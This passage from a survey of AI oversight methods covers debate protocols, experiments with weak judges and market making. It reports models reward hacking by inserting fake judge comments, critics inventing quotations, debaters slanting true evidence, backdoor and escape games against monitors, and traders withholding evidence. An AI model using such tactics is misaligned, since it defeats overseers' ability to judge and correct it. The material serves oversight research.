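Now suppose Alice says that 50 out of 99 papers support the assumption. A single error among the 50 would overturn the majority, and checking one of them at random would find it only one time in 50. Under the new rules, Bob can win by pointing out that her argument is this fragile. Li and colleagues consider this a natural restriction, because people should distrust an argument that depends on fuzzy human judgements but can't survive one mistake.

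The calculation works for any agreed rule. Bob gives each sub-claim *i* a weight *t*ᵢ of zero or more. Every set of answers whose reversal would change the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1, and Bob chooses the weights that meet this condition with the smallest overall total. That total is the sensitivity, which mathematicians call *fractional block sensitivity*, and it equals the ρ in the earlier definition of stability. Bob then picks sub-claim *i* with probability *t*ᵢ divided by the total.

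If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her false answers would change it, so those answers have a combined weight of at least 1. The total weight of all her answers is at most ρ, because otherwise she would already have lost. So with probability at least 1/ρ, Bob picks a sub-claim that Alice answered falsely. Alice must then defend that false answer in the next round, where the same reasoning applies. Over *d* rounds, the chance of catching a false claim is at least 1/ρ^*d*.

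The table shows what this means if each claim in a three-round debate rests on the same kind of evidence.

| What Alice says | Sensitivity | Chance of exposing a false claim, one round | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of the papers support it, and a majority is enough | 4 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 64 |
| 50 of 99 papers support it, and a majority is enough | 50 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 125,000 |
| All 99 steps are right, and every one is necessary | 99 | 1 in 99 | 1 in 970,299 |

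If each claim splits into 99 parts, three rounds of splitting produce 99³ = 970,299 small claims, and an overseer without debate would have to check them all to be sure of the answer. With a sensitivity of 4, the chance of catching a false claim in one debate is at least 1/4³, or 1 in 64. One debate is therefore weak evidence, but after 293 debates, each ending in a single human judgement, the chance of having caught a false claim is at least 99%. In the bottom row of the table, debate is no more efficient than checking claims at random.

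The number of debates still grows quickly with depth. Ten rounds at a sensitivity of 4 would require nearly five million debates for the same 99%. Li and colleagues' method takes much less work than checking everything, but long chains of reasoning still require many debates even when each link is robust.

### The guarantee and its limit

If Alice's claim is true, she can win every time, whatever Bob does, provided she knows the right answer to every sub-claim and can split each claim so that the sensitivity stays within the limit. If the claim is false, Bob can catch it with the probability above, whatever Alice does. This holds for each individual question, whereas the guarantee for prover-estimator debate is an average over many questions. Each debater also has a good strategy that doesn't depend on the other's. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, which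 Li and colleagues expect to make training less stable.

They also prove that no method of the same kind can do much better. Suppose every split in the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and that Bob and the judge can see the entire argument. To be right with probability 1 − ε whether the claim is true or false, they must together obtain at least

(1 − 2ε) ρ^*d*

human judgements. For 99% accuracy with a sensitivity of 4 and three rounds, that is 63, compared with the protocol's 293. The gap comes from the repetition needed for high confidence and does not grow with depth.

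The proof starts from a true claim and a checker that asks *m* questions about the small claims at the bottom. There is always some set of bottom-level answers that would make the original claim false if reversed, and the checker asks about any of them with probability at most *m*/ρ^*d*. If *m* is small compared with ρ^*d*, the checker will usually get the same answers whether the original claim is true or false, and so can't tell the two cases apart.

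This limit assumes that the questions at the bottom are all different, since otherwise one answer might settle many of them. It also assumes that human judgement is a *black box*, meaning that Bob and the judge can ask for verdicts but know nothing about how people reach them. If Bob recognised the false sub-claim, Bob could go straight to it, and one debate would be enough. The limit therefore matters most for obfuscated arguments, where Bob can't tell which sub-claim is false. Li and colleagues leave open whether Bob's own ability to solve problems, or some knowledge of how people judge, could lead to a better protocol.

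### Applying the protocol to a plan without precedent

In the earlier example, Alice claims that staggering the opening hours of a town's schools and large employers for ten years will reduce traffic. Suppose this depends on whether at least eight of the town's 12 largest employers keep to their assigned hours, and Alice answers that each of the 12 will. At least five of her 12 answers would have to be wrong for the plan to fail, so the sensitivity is 12/5 = 2.4. If the plan needed all 12 employers, the sensitivity would be 12. Over three rounds, the chance of exposing a false claim would be 1 in 14 in the first case and 1 in 1,728 in the second. Debate can therefore check a plan much more easily if the plan would still work when some employers don't keep to their hours.

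The debate eventually reaches a question such as whether the hospital will keep its assigned hours until the plan ends. The debaters can narrow this down to facts the judge can look up, such as the notice period in the staff's contracts, but somebody still has to make a prediction. The protocol treats the human's verdict as the truth. It can therefore show what people would conclude if they checked every piece of the argument, but they could still be wrong about the next ten years.

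Their errors may also all lean the same way. Irving and colleagues worried about *belief bias*, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion fits what one already believes. A vote among several judges reduces random mistakes but not a bias they share. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving gave an example from his own field, saying that many organisations plan to use these methods for automated safety research and that people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes. Using an AI model as the judge may not help, since *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that people did better than the models.

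One safeguard in the original proposal is to reward a debater that admits ignorance and can justify it. If Alice shows that nobody can yet know how the hospital will behave, the judge should prefer this to a confident guess. The judge has to demand good reasons, because otherwise a debater could plead ignorance about everything and never lose.

The way Alice splits the claim must also be sound. The claim that eight employers are enough is a prediction too, and debating individual employers doesn't test it. The judge can refuse any split that isn't obviously valid, but will then reject some good plans that are hard to explain. Judging whether the plan is worth carrying out is harder still, because there is no agreed rule for weighing its benefits against its drawbacks. Irving and colleagues propose that one debater summarise all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary.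 They expect this to work when the considerations simply add up, and are unsure about other cases.

A good plan may also rest on knowledge that nobody can break into steps. According to Barnes and Christiano, experts are often justified in being 90% confident from experience, even when they can't prove their conclusion to a layperson step by step. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that an AI's advantage over people probably comes less from computation than from facts it has learned about the world. An AI that had learned from the traffic records of thousands of towns might be right about this town but lose the debate because it couldn't break what it knows into steps.

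The judge also hears only what the debaters bring up. The debate could reach the right verdict on traffic and still miss that the new hours would leave the town's evening sports clubs without coaches, if neither debater thinks of it. Two copies of the same model are especially likely to overlook the same things, but very different models know different things, and Irving says that Bob has to know what Alice knows, since otherwise Alice can make arguments that Bob can't answer. An overseer therefore has to accept some shared blind spots to get an evenly matched debate.

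Debaters may also leave out things they know. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater usually has many honest ways to win and can choose among them to serve some other goal. For example, a system that favoured one bus company could defend the traffic claim with true examples that all put that company in a good light. In their mathematical model, the slant in each round can be too small to affect the verdict, while the total information it conveys grows in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose checking for slants that persist over several rounds, which limits the particular strategy they studied but gives the judge more work.

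The overseer could ask for a separate debate on whether the plan has any serious side effects. If Bob names one, such as the loss of the sports clubs, the judge can look into it. But Alice's claim that there are none would be false if she had overlooked just one. The protocol handles this kind of argument worst, and nobody can list all of the sub-claims.

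## Does an independent critic help a weaker judge in practice?

An independent critic sometimes helps a weaker judge a lot. In the experiments closest to checking an unmatched proposal, a strong model answers a question, a second copy of that model assesses whether the answer is right, and a weaker model makes the final judgment. The judge reads the whole exchange, so the setup is much simpler than the debates in the theory, which narrow a dispute to one small claim. The critic made three of five judges much better at telling right answers from wrong ones and made no clear difference to the other two.

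### One answer, one critic and a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, an abstract reasoning benchmark in which each answer is a grid. Hidden tests showed whether a program was right, and a puzzle answer had to match the target grid exactly, so the researchers could grade every verdict the judge gave. The judge saw the problem and the proposed answer, but not the tests or the target grid.

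The proposer writes an answer, and the critic agrees or disagrees with it without offering an alternative. Both then argue for two rounds before the judge gives a verdict. In the baseline, called *consultancy*, only the proposer argues. The researchers also tried shorter versions in which the judge saw only the answer, or the answer and the critic's opening.

They scored the judges by *macro-F1*, the average of two F1 scores, one for the judge's "correct" verdicts and one for its "incorrect" verdicts:

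macro-F1 = (F1 for "correct" + F1 for "incorrect") / 2.

Macro-F1 penalises a judge that accepts everything. If 74% of the answers are right, that judge is 74% accurate, but its F1 score is 0.85 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.42. The table gives macro-F1 multiplied by 100. The proposer and critic are always the same model, which could solve more of the problems than the judge.

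| Task | Debaters | Judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
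| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points on the first three pairings. The differences on the other two could be due to chance, and the experiment was probably large enough to detect a gain of more than three to five points. When the judge was given a simpler prompt, the gain in the first result fell to 7 points, because the judge did better without the critic than it had under the original prompt.

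One critique gave nearly all of the benefit of a full debate. In the three successful pairings, judges reached the same verdict after one critique as after a full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Giving the judge more argument from the proposer's side did not help. When the researchers added a second consultant with its own answer, the large Qwen judge did no better than with a single consultant, and the small Qwen judge did worse.

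The critic's main effect was to make judges endorse fewer wrong answers. When the large Qwen judge saw a critique as well as the answer, it accepted wrong answers 35 percentage points less often and right answers 2 points more often. Claude Opus 4.5, by contrast, too often rejected answers it could not have found itself. The critique made it accept right answers 33 points more often, but also wrong ones 8.5 points more often. An overseer could likewise accept wrong proposals or reject right ones when they have no counterpart in its own work.

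In June 2026 the researchers reported further results in *When does debate help a weak judge*. A commenter objected that macro-F1 can favour a judge that accepts about as often as it rejects, even if it is only guessing. The researchers calculated that if two judges guessed at the acceptance rates measured for the large Qwen judge, their macro-F1 scores would differ by only about one point. Debate raised plain accuracy by 8 to 11 points on the three successful pairings.

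The update also added three pairings on mathematics problems, for a total of five successes out of eight. One of the new successes is weak evidence that a critic helps. The judge gpt-oss-20B scored 75.0 when it saw only the answer, 68.2 after the proposer argued for it, and 74.6 after a full debate. The critic undid the harm from the proposer's argument, but an overseer would have done just as well by reading only the answer.

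### What makes a critic useful

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for a critic to help a weaker judge. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of merely repeating them.

In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at checking answers, so the judge had nothing to gain by listening to it. The debaters in all five pairings were better at checking answers than at producing them (models that solved 60% to 74% of problems scored 76% to 91% as checkers), so that advantage alone isn't enough for debate to help.

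The researchers tested this by replacing the large Qwen judge with the same model as the debaters. The judge's score in consultancy rose from 69 to 80.5, while its score in debate stayed at about 84. The gain from debate shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the better judge could find most of the errors itself.

To study the second condition, the researchers reviewed transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict and recorded how often it had done some checking of its own, such as tracing a program on an example.

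| Judge | Checked, answer alone | Checked, answer and one critique |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 25% |

The last two judges checked much less once they had a critique to read, and mostly summarised it. Neither condition held for these pairings, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The lack of the first may be enough to explain the failures, since even a careful judge gains little from a critic no better than itself.

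The successful judges also may not have judged independently. Their scores were within three points of the critic's, as one would expect if they had simply adopted its verdict. In the later update, the large Qwen judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Some of that drop is explained by the fact that questions the critic gets wrong are probably harder, but the researchers suspect that judges are often "rubber stamping" the critic's verdict.

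If so, the critic is doing the overseer's job, and the overseer is trusting a model as strong as the one under review. That was fairly safe in this experiment because the critic had no incentive to mislead anyone. Before relying on a critic elsewhere, an overseer can test the judge alone, the critic alone, and the judge with the critic on questions with known answers. The questions the critic gets wrong are the most informative because they show whether the judge ever overrules it.

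Elasky and colleagues call their two conditions a hypothesis because the conditions are based on five pairings. They do not know whether the results apply to tasks that lack automatic checks, such as judging a long-term plan.

### Why hidden information made debate look stronger

Earlier experiments on debate gave conflicting results, largely because some hid information from the judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Each debater defended one of two answers and could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine.

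| Share of correct verdicts | AI judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The judges' answers were initially close to chance because they couldn't read the story, and a genuine quotation from it could settle the question. A lone consultant defending the wrong answer could omit that quotation, but an opponent had a strong reason to supply it. Debate therefore worked partly as a way of finding evidence. An AI judge was right 92.5% of the time when it could read the whole story, compared with 76% with debate.

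The baseline was also easy to beat. The consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge that always accepted its answer would be right only 50% of the time. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the debate researcher Julian Michael says that the AI judge in one early study accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time. A later study, which trained a model to debate and used a better-calibrated judge, still found that stronger debaters made the judge more accurate.

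*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions. Debate beat consultancy on every task. When nothing was hidden from the judge, however, debate was slightly better or no better than letting the judge answer alone, and for the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, it was worse.

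One version of their experiment is closer to an ordinary proposal because the first model chose which answer to defend. With no opponent, judges were about as convinced by wrong answers as by right ones. With one, they caught wrong answers much more often but also rejected right answers slightly more often. If the stronger system is usually right, those extra rejections can outweigh the errors caught, as with any judge of a very accurate system.

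The hidden-story results are most relevant when the system has read something the overseer has not, such as thousands of pages of company records, and the overseer can check quotations against the source. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which its answer was right. The results give less reason to expect success when the overseer has all the documents but doesn't understand them.

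### People and AI models as judges

Much of this research uses AI judges because they are cheap, but people may respond to debate differently. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* compared the two using 507 human judgments and more than 75,000 AI judgments. The researchers wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One pair concerned whether US policy in the 1970s limited an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Judges chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 arguing for opposite sides, and chose again.

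The human judges in the debate condition improved from 41.3% to 57.6% correct. Other participants, who had a consultant, went from 51.25% to 48.75%, a difference that could be due to chance. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports a similar weakness in conversations with a single AI persuader. When listeners were unsure, the AI was as persuasive arguing for falsehoods as for truths. People who were already confident of the truth were harder to mislead, but an overseer seldom has that confidence about an unfamiliar proposal.

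About half of the human participants started with a false belief about the general topic. The AI models already had many of the facts, so the researchers also ran versions in which they told each model to hold a true or false belief about the topic.

| AI judge | Own knowledge: before → after debate | Assigned belief: before → after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% → 90% | 52% → 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% → 79% | 52% → 51% |
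| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% → 96% | 53% → 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% → 91% | 50% → 60% |
| GPT-4o | 86% → 85% | 54% → 61% |

Only three of these changes were statistically significant: GPT-5.2's gain when using its own knowledge, and the gains of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o with an assigned belief. A much weaker model, Gemma 3 4B, dropped from 72% to 48% when using its own knowledge. Debate did help some AI judges, so the paper's title is a little too sweeping.

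The results also don't show that people make better judges. After debate, people were right 58% of the time, while the five models in the table were right at least 79% of the time when they could use their own knowledge. People improved more because they started with more to learn. Comparing people with models that were assigned beliefs is fairer, but the instructions told a model both to hold a view and to change it if given good reasons, so its answers may partly reflect which instruction it followed.

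The researchers tentatively suggest that debate works best when the gap in ability between judge and debater is moderate. A judge as good as the debaters learns little from them, and a very weak one can't follow the arguments. This is consistent with the poor results of the small Gemma judges, and with the smaller gain that Elasky and colleagues found when they made the judge as strong as the debaters. But the researchers who suggest it did not vary the gap directly, and people differ from AI models in more than ability.

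Human judges were more reliable when the researchers combined their votes. When confident people's votes counted for more, group accuracy rose from 46% before debate to 65% after it, while discussion among the judges added nothing. Confidence was also useful for assessing individual judges. Those who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, but they gave only 28% of the verdicts. An overseer who acted only on those verdicts would still be wrong a quarter of the time and would leave most proposals undecided.

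### When models learn to win

In most experiments so far, the debaters only followed instructions and were not trained to win. If a company used a judge's verdicts as a training reward, the stronger system would have many chances to discover what fools that judge. It could then earn higher scores without doing better work, which is called *reward hacking*.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge or an opponent, and by 30% of the way through training it did this in about 90% of its answers. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and the model's scores kept rising while its accuracy fell.

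With a critic that trained alongside the proposer, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The proposer's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained the proposer on the true answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more useful than the higher peak because, without an answer key, nobody can tell when accuracy has started to fall and training should stop.

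The critic also learned to fool the judge. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing at great length, until the researchers limited it to between 50 and 150 words. When they weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning, the critic invented quotations and accused the proposer of misreading the question. Letting the proposer reply made the weakened judge more reliable. Replies had not helped in Elasky and colleagues' experiment, but the critic there had not been trained to win. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will normally teach models to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

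Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* describes a test that requires no training. The researchers generated 50 solutions to each of 28 questions and 50 critiques of each solution, then selected the ones that did best with the judge. On programming questions, choosing the judge's favourite solutions lowered accuracy, and adding an ordinary critic reversed this. Selecting the most effective critiques added almost nothing more. With so few questions, the researchers could have missed a small benefit, but the result suggests that an overseer can get much of a critic's value without training a special one.

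### How success changes as the capability gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how oversight holds up as the system becomes stronger than its overseer. They had models of many different abilities play against one another in four games:

- In the debate game, a judge tries to pick the right side.
- In Mafia, a party game, villagers try to identify a hidden killer.
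- In the backdoor game, a reviewer looks for sabotage hidden in a program.
- In the wargame, a monitor tries to stop an AI system from escaping.

They rated the players with *Elo*, the system used in chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is *G* and its opponent's is *H*, the overseer's chance of success is

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

The overseer has a 50% chance of winning against an opponent with an equal rating and a 9% chance against one rated 400 points higher. These ratings measure skill at one game. The researchers also rated general ability and measured how quickly skill at each game rose with it.

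They then considered *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game over an opponent of equal general ability, and that game skill rises point for point with general ability. Overseeing a system that is 400 points stronger in one step succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, all four succeed only 52% of the time, because each additional step is another chance to fail.

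The researchers used their measured ratings and the best number of steps to estimate these chances of success when the system is 400 points stronger in general ability.

| Game | Overseer succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor | 10.0% |
| Wargame | 9.4% |

Debate's lead over the other games is misleading, because a judge who guesses is right half the time, while random players almost never win those games. The estimate for debate is barely better than guessing. For most of the games, the estimates fall further as the gap grows, and for debate they level off at about 50%.

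The ratings behind the debate figure are somewhat more encouraging. Judges with greater general ability judged better, while stronger debaters were no better at defeating the judge, probably because each faced an equally strong opponent. An overseer may therefore gain more by improving the judge than by limiting how persuasive the debaters are. This depends on the debaters opposing each other, and the researchers note that advanced models might instead cooperate to deceive the judge.

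The backdoor game is the closest to a proposal with no counterpart in the overseer's own work, since the reviewer has no clean copy of the program to compare it with. Stronger models won more often because their backdoors were more likely to work, and the working ones were no harder for reviewers to spot. But these backdoors only had to pass automated tests and were often obvious to people. The models had also been told to deceive but not trained to, so the estimates could be too optimistic for a system that had learned to hide its sabotage.

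## Could predicting the overseer's final opinion replace a comparison?

In a debate, the overseer has to read arguments about every proposal. *Market making* instead trains an AI model to predict what the overseer would conclude after reading all the relevant arguments, so the overseer can later ask for the prediction without reading the arguments. *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposed it as a variant of debate. The overseer never has to produce their own answer, but does have to give a considered verdict on many training questions. Critics doubt that the training would lead the model to predict true answers, and the main experiments so far have used models not trained for the task.

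### How the training works

The method uses two models. The *predictor* gives the probability that the overseer will end up answering yes to a question, and the *trader* looks for arguments that would change this prediction. Training on one question has four steps:

1. The predictor reads the question and any arguments so far, then gives a probability *p*ₜ, where *t* is the number of the round.
2. The trader adds the argument that it expects to move the prediction furthest, in either direction.
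3. The models repeat these two steps until the prediction stops changing or the rounds run out.
4. The overseer reads the question and all the arguments, then gives a final probability *h* that the answer is yes.

Training adjusts each model to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how badly it did. The predictor's loss in round *t* is

−*h* log *p*ₜ − (1 − *h*) log(1 − *p*ₜ),

which is smallest when *p*ₜ equals *h*. The trader's loss is

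−|*p*ₜ₊₁ − *p*ₜ|,

so it does best when its argument causes the largest possible change. After the last argument, the overseer's *h* can take the place of the next prediction.

For example, an AI system reports that clause 14 of a lease contradicts clause 3, which the editor hadn't noticed. After reading the arguments, the editor puts the probability that the clauses conflict at 0.2.

| Latest argument | Prediction | Trader's reward | Predictor's loss |
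|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.6 | none | 0.84 |
| Clause 3 allows subletting and clause 14 forbids it | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.86 |
| Clause 14 applies only to the garage | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.50 |

The last prediction is as good as possible, and its loss is above zero only because the editor is still unsure. On a similar lease, the predictor would do better to start near 0.2, taking the garage into account before the trader mentions it. If training succeeds, the predictor eventually takes into account every argument the trader could make, so none of them changes its prediction. The team then discards the trader and uses the predictor alone.

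The name comes from prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens. If a share costs 40 cents, the market puts the chance of the event at about 40%. Now imagine a trader who can change that chance. With a budget *B*, a price *p* and a new probability *q*, the trader's expected return is

*B* × max(*q*/*p*, (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

A trader with $100 who can raise the chance from 40% to 70% buys 250 "yes" shares at 40 cents each, which are then worth $175 on average. A trader who can instead lower it to 10% buys 167 "no" shares at 60 cents each, which are then worth $150 on average. Larger changes in either direction earn more.

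If the price stays at 40 cents while such traders are active, it must already reflect everything they could do. In market making, the event is the overseer answering yes, and the trader changes the probability of that answer by making arguments. A stable prediction should therefore match what the overseer would believe after hearing every argument the trader could find.

### Why the overseer needs no answer of their own

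A cross-check of the lease would only show that clause 14 isn't on the editor's list. Market making needs only the editor's verdict after reading the clauses and the arguments about them. Any proposal, with or without a counterpart, can be turned into a question for the overseer, such as whether a finding is correct or whether a town should adopt a plan. The overseer also doesn't have to judge every proposal, because the predictor should be able to apply what it learned in training to new ones.

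But the overseer's verdict serves as the reference answer, so the predictor also learns the overseer's mistakes. If the editor would misread clause 14 however well anyone explained it, a perfect predictor would reproduce the misreading.

Hubinger also describes a version for open questions, where the predictor gives a probability to every possible answer. Its loss is then the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the overseer's final answer. The trader's reward is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of the new prediction from the old one, a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ:

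sum over all answers *a* of new(*a*) × log(new(*a*) / old(*a*)).

With natural logarithms, the trader earns 0.37 for an argument that shifts the predictor from 50–50 between two answers to 90–10. This version could give the overseer a plan or an explanation they could not have written.

Hubinger argues that the result should be at least as good as debate's, because the prediction has to withstand arguments for every position and a debate covers only two. Bowman and colleagues point out that both methods sometimes reward a model for presenting misleading arguments. The overseer might find a false argument more convincing than any true one, even after hearing both. Hubinger accepts this risk and hopes *cross-examination* would reduce it. Each argument would come with a saved copy of the trader that wrote it. In the next round, the trader could question that copy or inspect its internal workings.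 Exposing a lie would move the prediction back, which would earn the trader a reward.

A prediction can also be stable for a bad reason. In the discussion of the post, one commenter imagined a message telling the overseer to run out of the room. The overseer would never read later arguments, so those arguments could not change the overseer's mind and the prediction would stay the same.

The trader must also be *myopic*, meaning that it cares only about its reward in the current round. Suppose it has a document that would move the prediction from 0.2 to 0.8 and settle the question. A myopic trader shows the document at once and earns 0.6. A trader that planned ahead could first use weaker evidence to move the prediction up by 0.2 and back down, twice, earning 0.8, and only then show the document. If the rounds ran out first, the overseer would never see it. Hubinger thinks that people could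 check for myopia more easily here than in debate, because they would only have to find out whether the model plans more than one step ahead at all. A debater has to plan within a debate, so they would have to find out whether its plans extend to later debates.

### Whether market making can handle as much as debate

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, liked the idea's simplicity but argued in the same discussion that market making could answer fewer questions than debate. The argument uses the same two complexity classes as the theory of debate, NP and PSPACE. NP contains problems where a right answer comes with evidence that is quick to check. PSPACE, which is probably much larger, contains every problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

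Shah placed debate at PSPACE because the judge only has to decide which of two arguments is better. In market making, the overseer has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments actually presented. Shah concluded that this works only when a short set of arguments can prove the answer, as in NP.

Suppose the overseer has to check the sum of 1,024 numbers but can add only two at a time. In a debate, the two sides can keep halving the list, as with the count of prime numbers, and reach a single number after ten splits. In market making, the overseer has no reason to trust a claim about half the list, so the trader would have to present all 1,023 additions.

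Hubinger replied that the trader could cite the predictor's own answers to smaller questions. The overseer would accept only two kinds of argument:

- The sum of a list with one number is that number.
- The sum of a longer list is *z*, because the predictor gives *x* for the first half and *y* for the second, and *x* + *y* = *z*.

In a list such as 3, 5, 2 and 7, the trader can earn a reward by pointing to any single number the predictor gets wrong, so training should remove such errors. The trader can then use the predictor's answers for single numbers to correct any error about the pairs, whose sums are 8 and 9. If the predictor gives 16 as the total for the whole list, the trader cites 8 and 9, and the overseer checks that they make 17. Once training is complete, the predictor gives the right total immediately, however long the list is.

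This argument extends beyond sums. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), Hubinger compared what various methods could achieve if every model were perfectly trained, and placed market making at EXP. This class contains the problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, including everything in PSPACE. A follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, soon reduced market making's advantage over other methods by proving the same result for *amplification*, in which a person answers hard questions with the help of a model trained to imitate people who have such help.

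Shah mainly objected to letting the overseer trust predictions that they can't check. A half-trained predictor might predict that 8 − 5 = 2 and that 2 + 5 = 8. The trader could cite each error to support the other, and the overseer would reward both. Anyone would notice the errors with numbers this small, but with long equations the overseer might be able to check only that each follows from the other. A town could have the same problem if the predictor predicts that staggered opening hours will work because employers will cooperate, and that employers will cooperate because the hours will work.

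Sums avoid this because each claim rests on claims about shorter lists, down to single numbers. Hubinger thought the overseer could in theory insist on such an order for any question a computer can answer. Shah doubted people could do this in practice, since it often isn't clear which of two questions is simpler. In a debate, the opponent can at least point out a circular argument short enough to fit in the transcript.

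Another commenter observed that the predictor is more likely to have made a mistake somewhere in a longer chain of smaller answers, and that the right answer may then not earn the better score. Adding 1,024 numbers in this way relies on 2,046 smaller predictions. If each has an independent 0.1% chance of introducing an error, the chance that all of them are right is 13%.

### When training may not settle on the truth

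Shah used a coin-flip example to question whether training would ever reach the stable point that Hubinger describes. Suppose the question is how many of 1,000 flipped coins landed heads, and the correct answer is 620. Both models can see all the coins. The overseer sees one coin per round for ten rounds and counts each unseen coin as half a head, so their estimate starts at 500.

If the trader reveals coins at random, each one moves the overseer's estimate up or down by half a head. The overseer will see 6.2 heads on average, so the average final estimate is

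6.2 + 990 / 2 = 501.2.

The predictor has to predict what the overseer will say, so its best opening answer is about 501, even though the true number, 620, is available to it.

The trader has a reason to continue like this, because it earns about half a point per round as long as the predictor can't predict which coins will come up. If the predictor gave the true number and never changed it, the trader would earn nothing. Shah suspected that the problem could remain even with enough rounds to reveal every coin, because the trader could sometimes reveal a coin and sometimes stay silent. The predictor then couldn't predict how much the overseer would see.

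Shah conceded that an overseer with a better rule could get the right answer here, but thought it unreasonable to expect people to find such a rule for every question. A trader could exploit the same weakness with a misleading sample. It might say that it picked 20 and 30 at random from 100 numbers, so the total should be about 2,500, when it really picked two of the largest and the total is about 1,000. Hubinger expected a later argument to correct this, which would remove the incentive to mislead. Shah replied that this works only if all the necessary corrections fit into the available rounds.

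Hubinger answered the coin example by defining myopia more strictly. Under his definition, the trader treats the predictor as fixed and chooses whatever moves it most now, without considering how the trader's own habits affect what the predictor has learned to expect. Shah thought training would fail at exactly this point, even with unlimited data, and considered writing a program to test the coin example. Hubinger agreed that ordinary training wouldn't guarantee this kind of myopia and that it was unknown whether extra checks would. Debate may be safer in this respect because one debater's gain is the other's loss, which Shah thought makes it possible to prove that training converges.

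### Questions that take people too long to think through

Wei Dai, another commenter, asked what the predictor would do with a question that takes people far longer to settle than anything in its training. Dai's example was asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. People still haven't settled this after centuries of discussion, partly because they don't fully understand whether voting is rational, or what stops bad ideas from spreading wildly where speech is free.

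If training always stops after a fixed number of rounds, the predictor learns to predict people's opinions at that point. On a hard question, those opinions may depend mostly on people's background and temperament. Hubinger intended training to continue until opinions stop changing. Dai then asked whether a predictor trained only on questions that people can settle would, on a question that takes longer, predict their eventual opinion or their opinion after as many rounds as the training questions took. Both kinds of predictor would perform equally well in training.

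Hubinger said nobody could really answer this, because it depends on facts about neural networks that people don't yet know. He guessed that scaling up the methods of the time would produce a deceptive model. Dai was especially concerned about urgent decisions with lasting effects, such as whether to join a new system of government run by AI. When an overseer faces a plan without precedent, there may likewise be no settled human opinion for the predictor to have learned from.

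### Rewarding information for its value in hindsight

*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) extends market making from yes-or-no questions to decisions in general. Its *marginal value mechanism* rewards each piece of information for how much it improved the overseer's decision, judged given everything revealed later.

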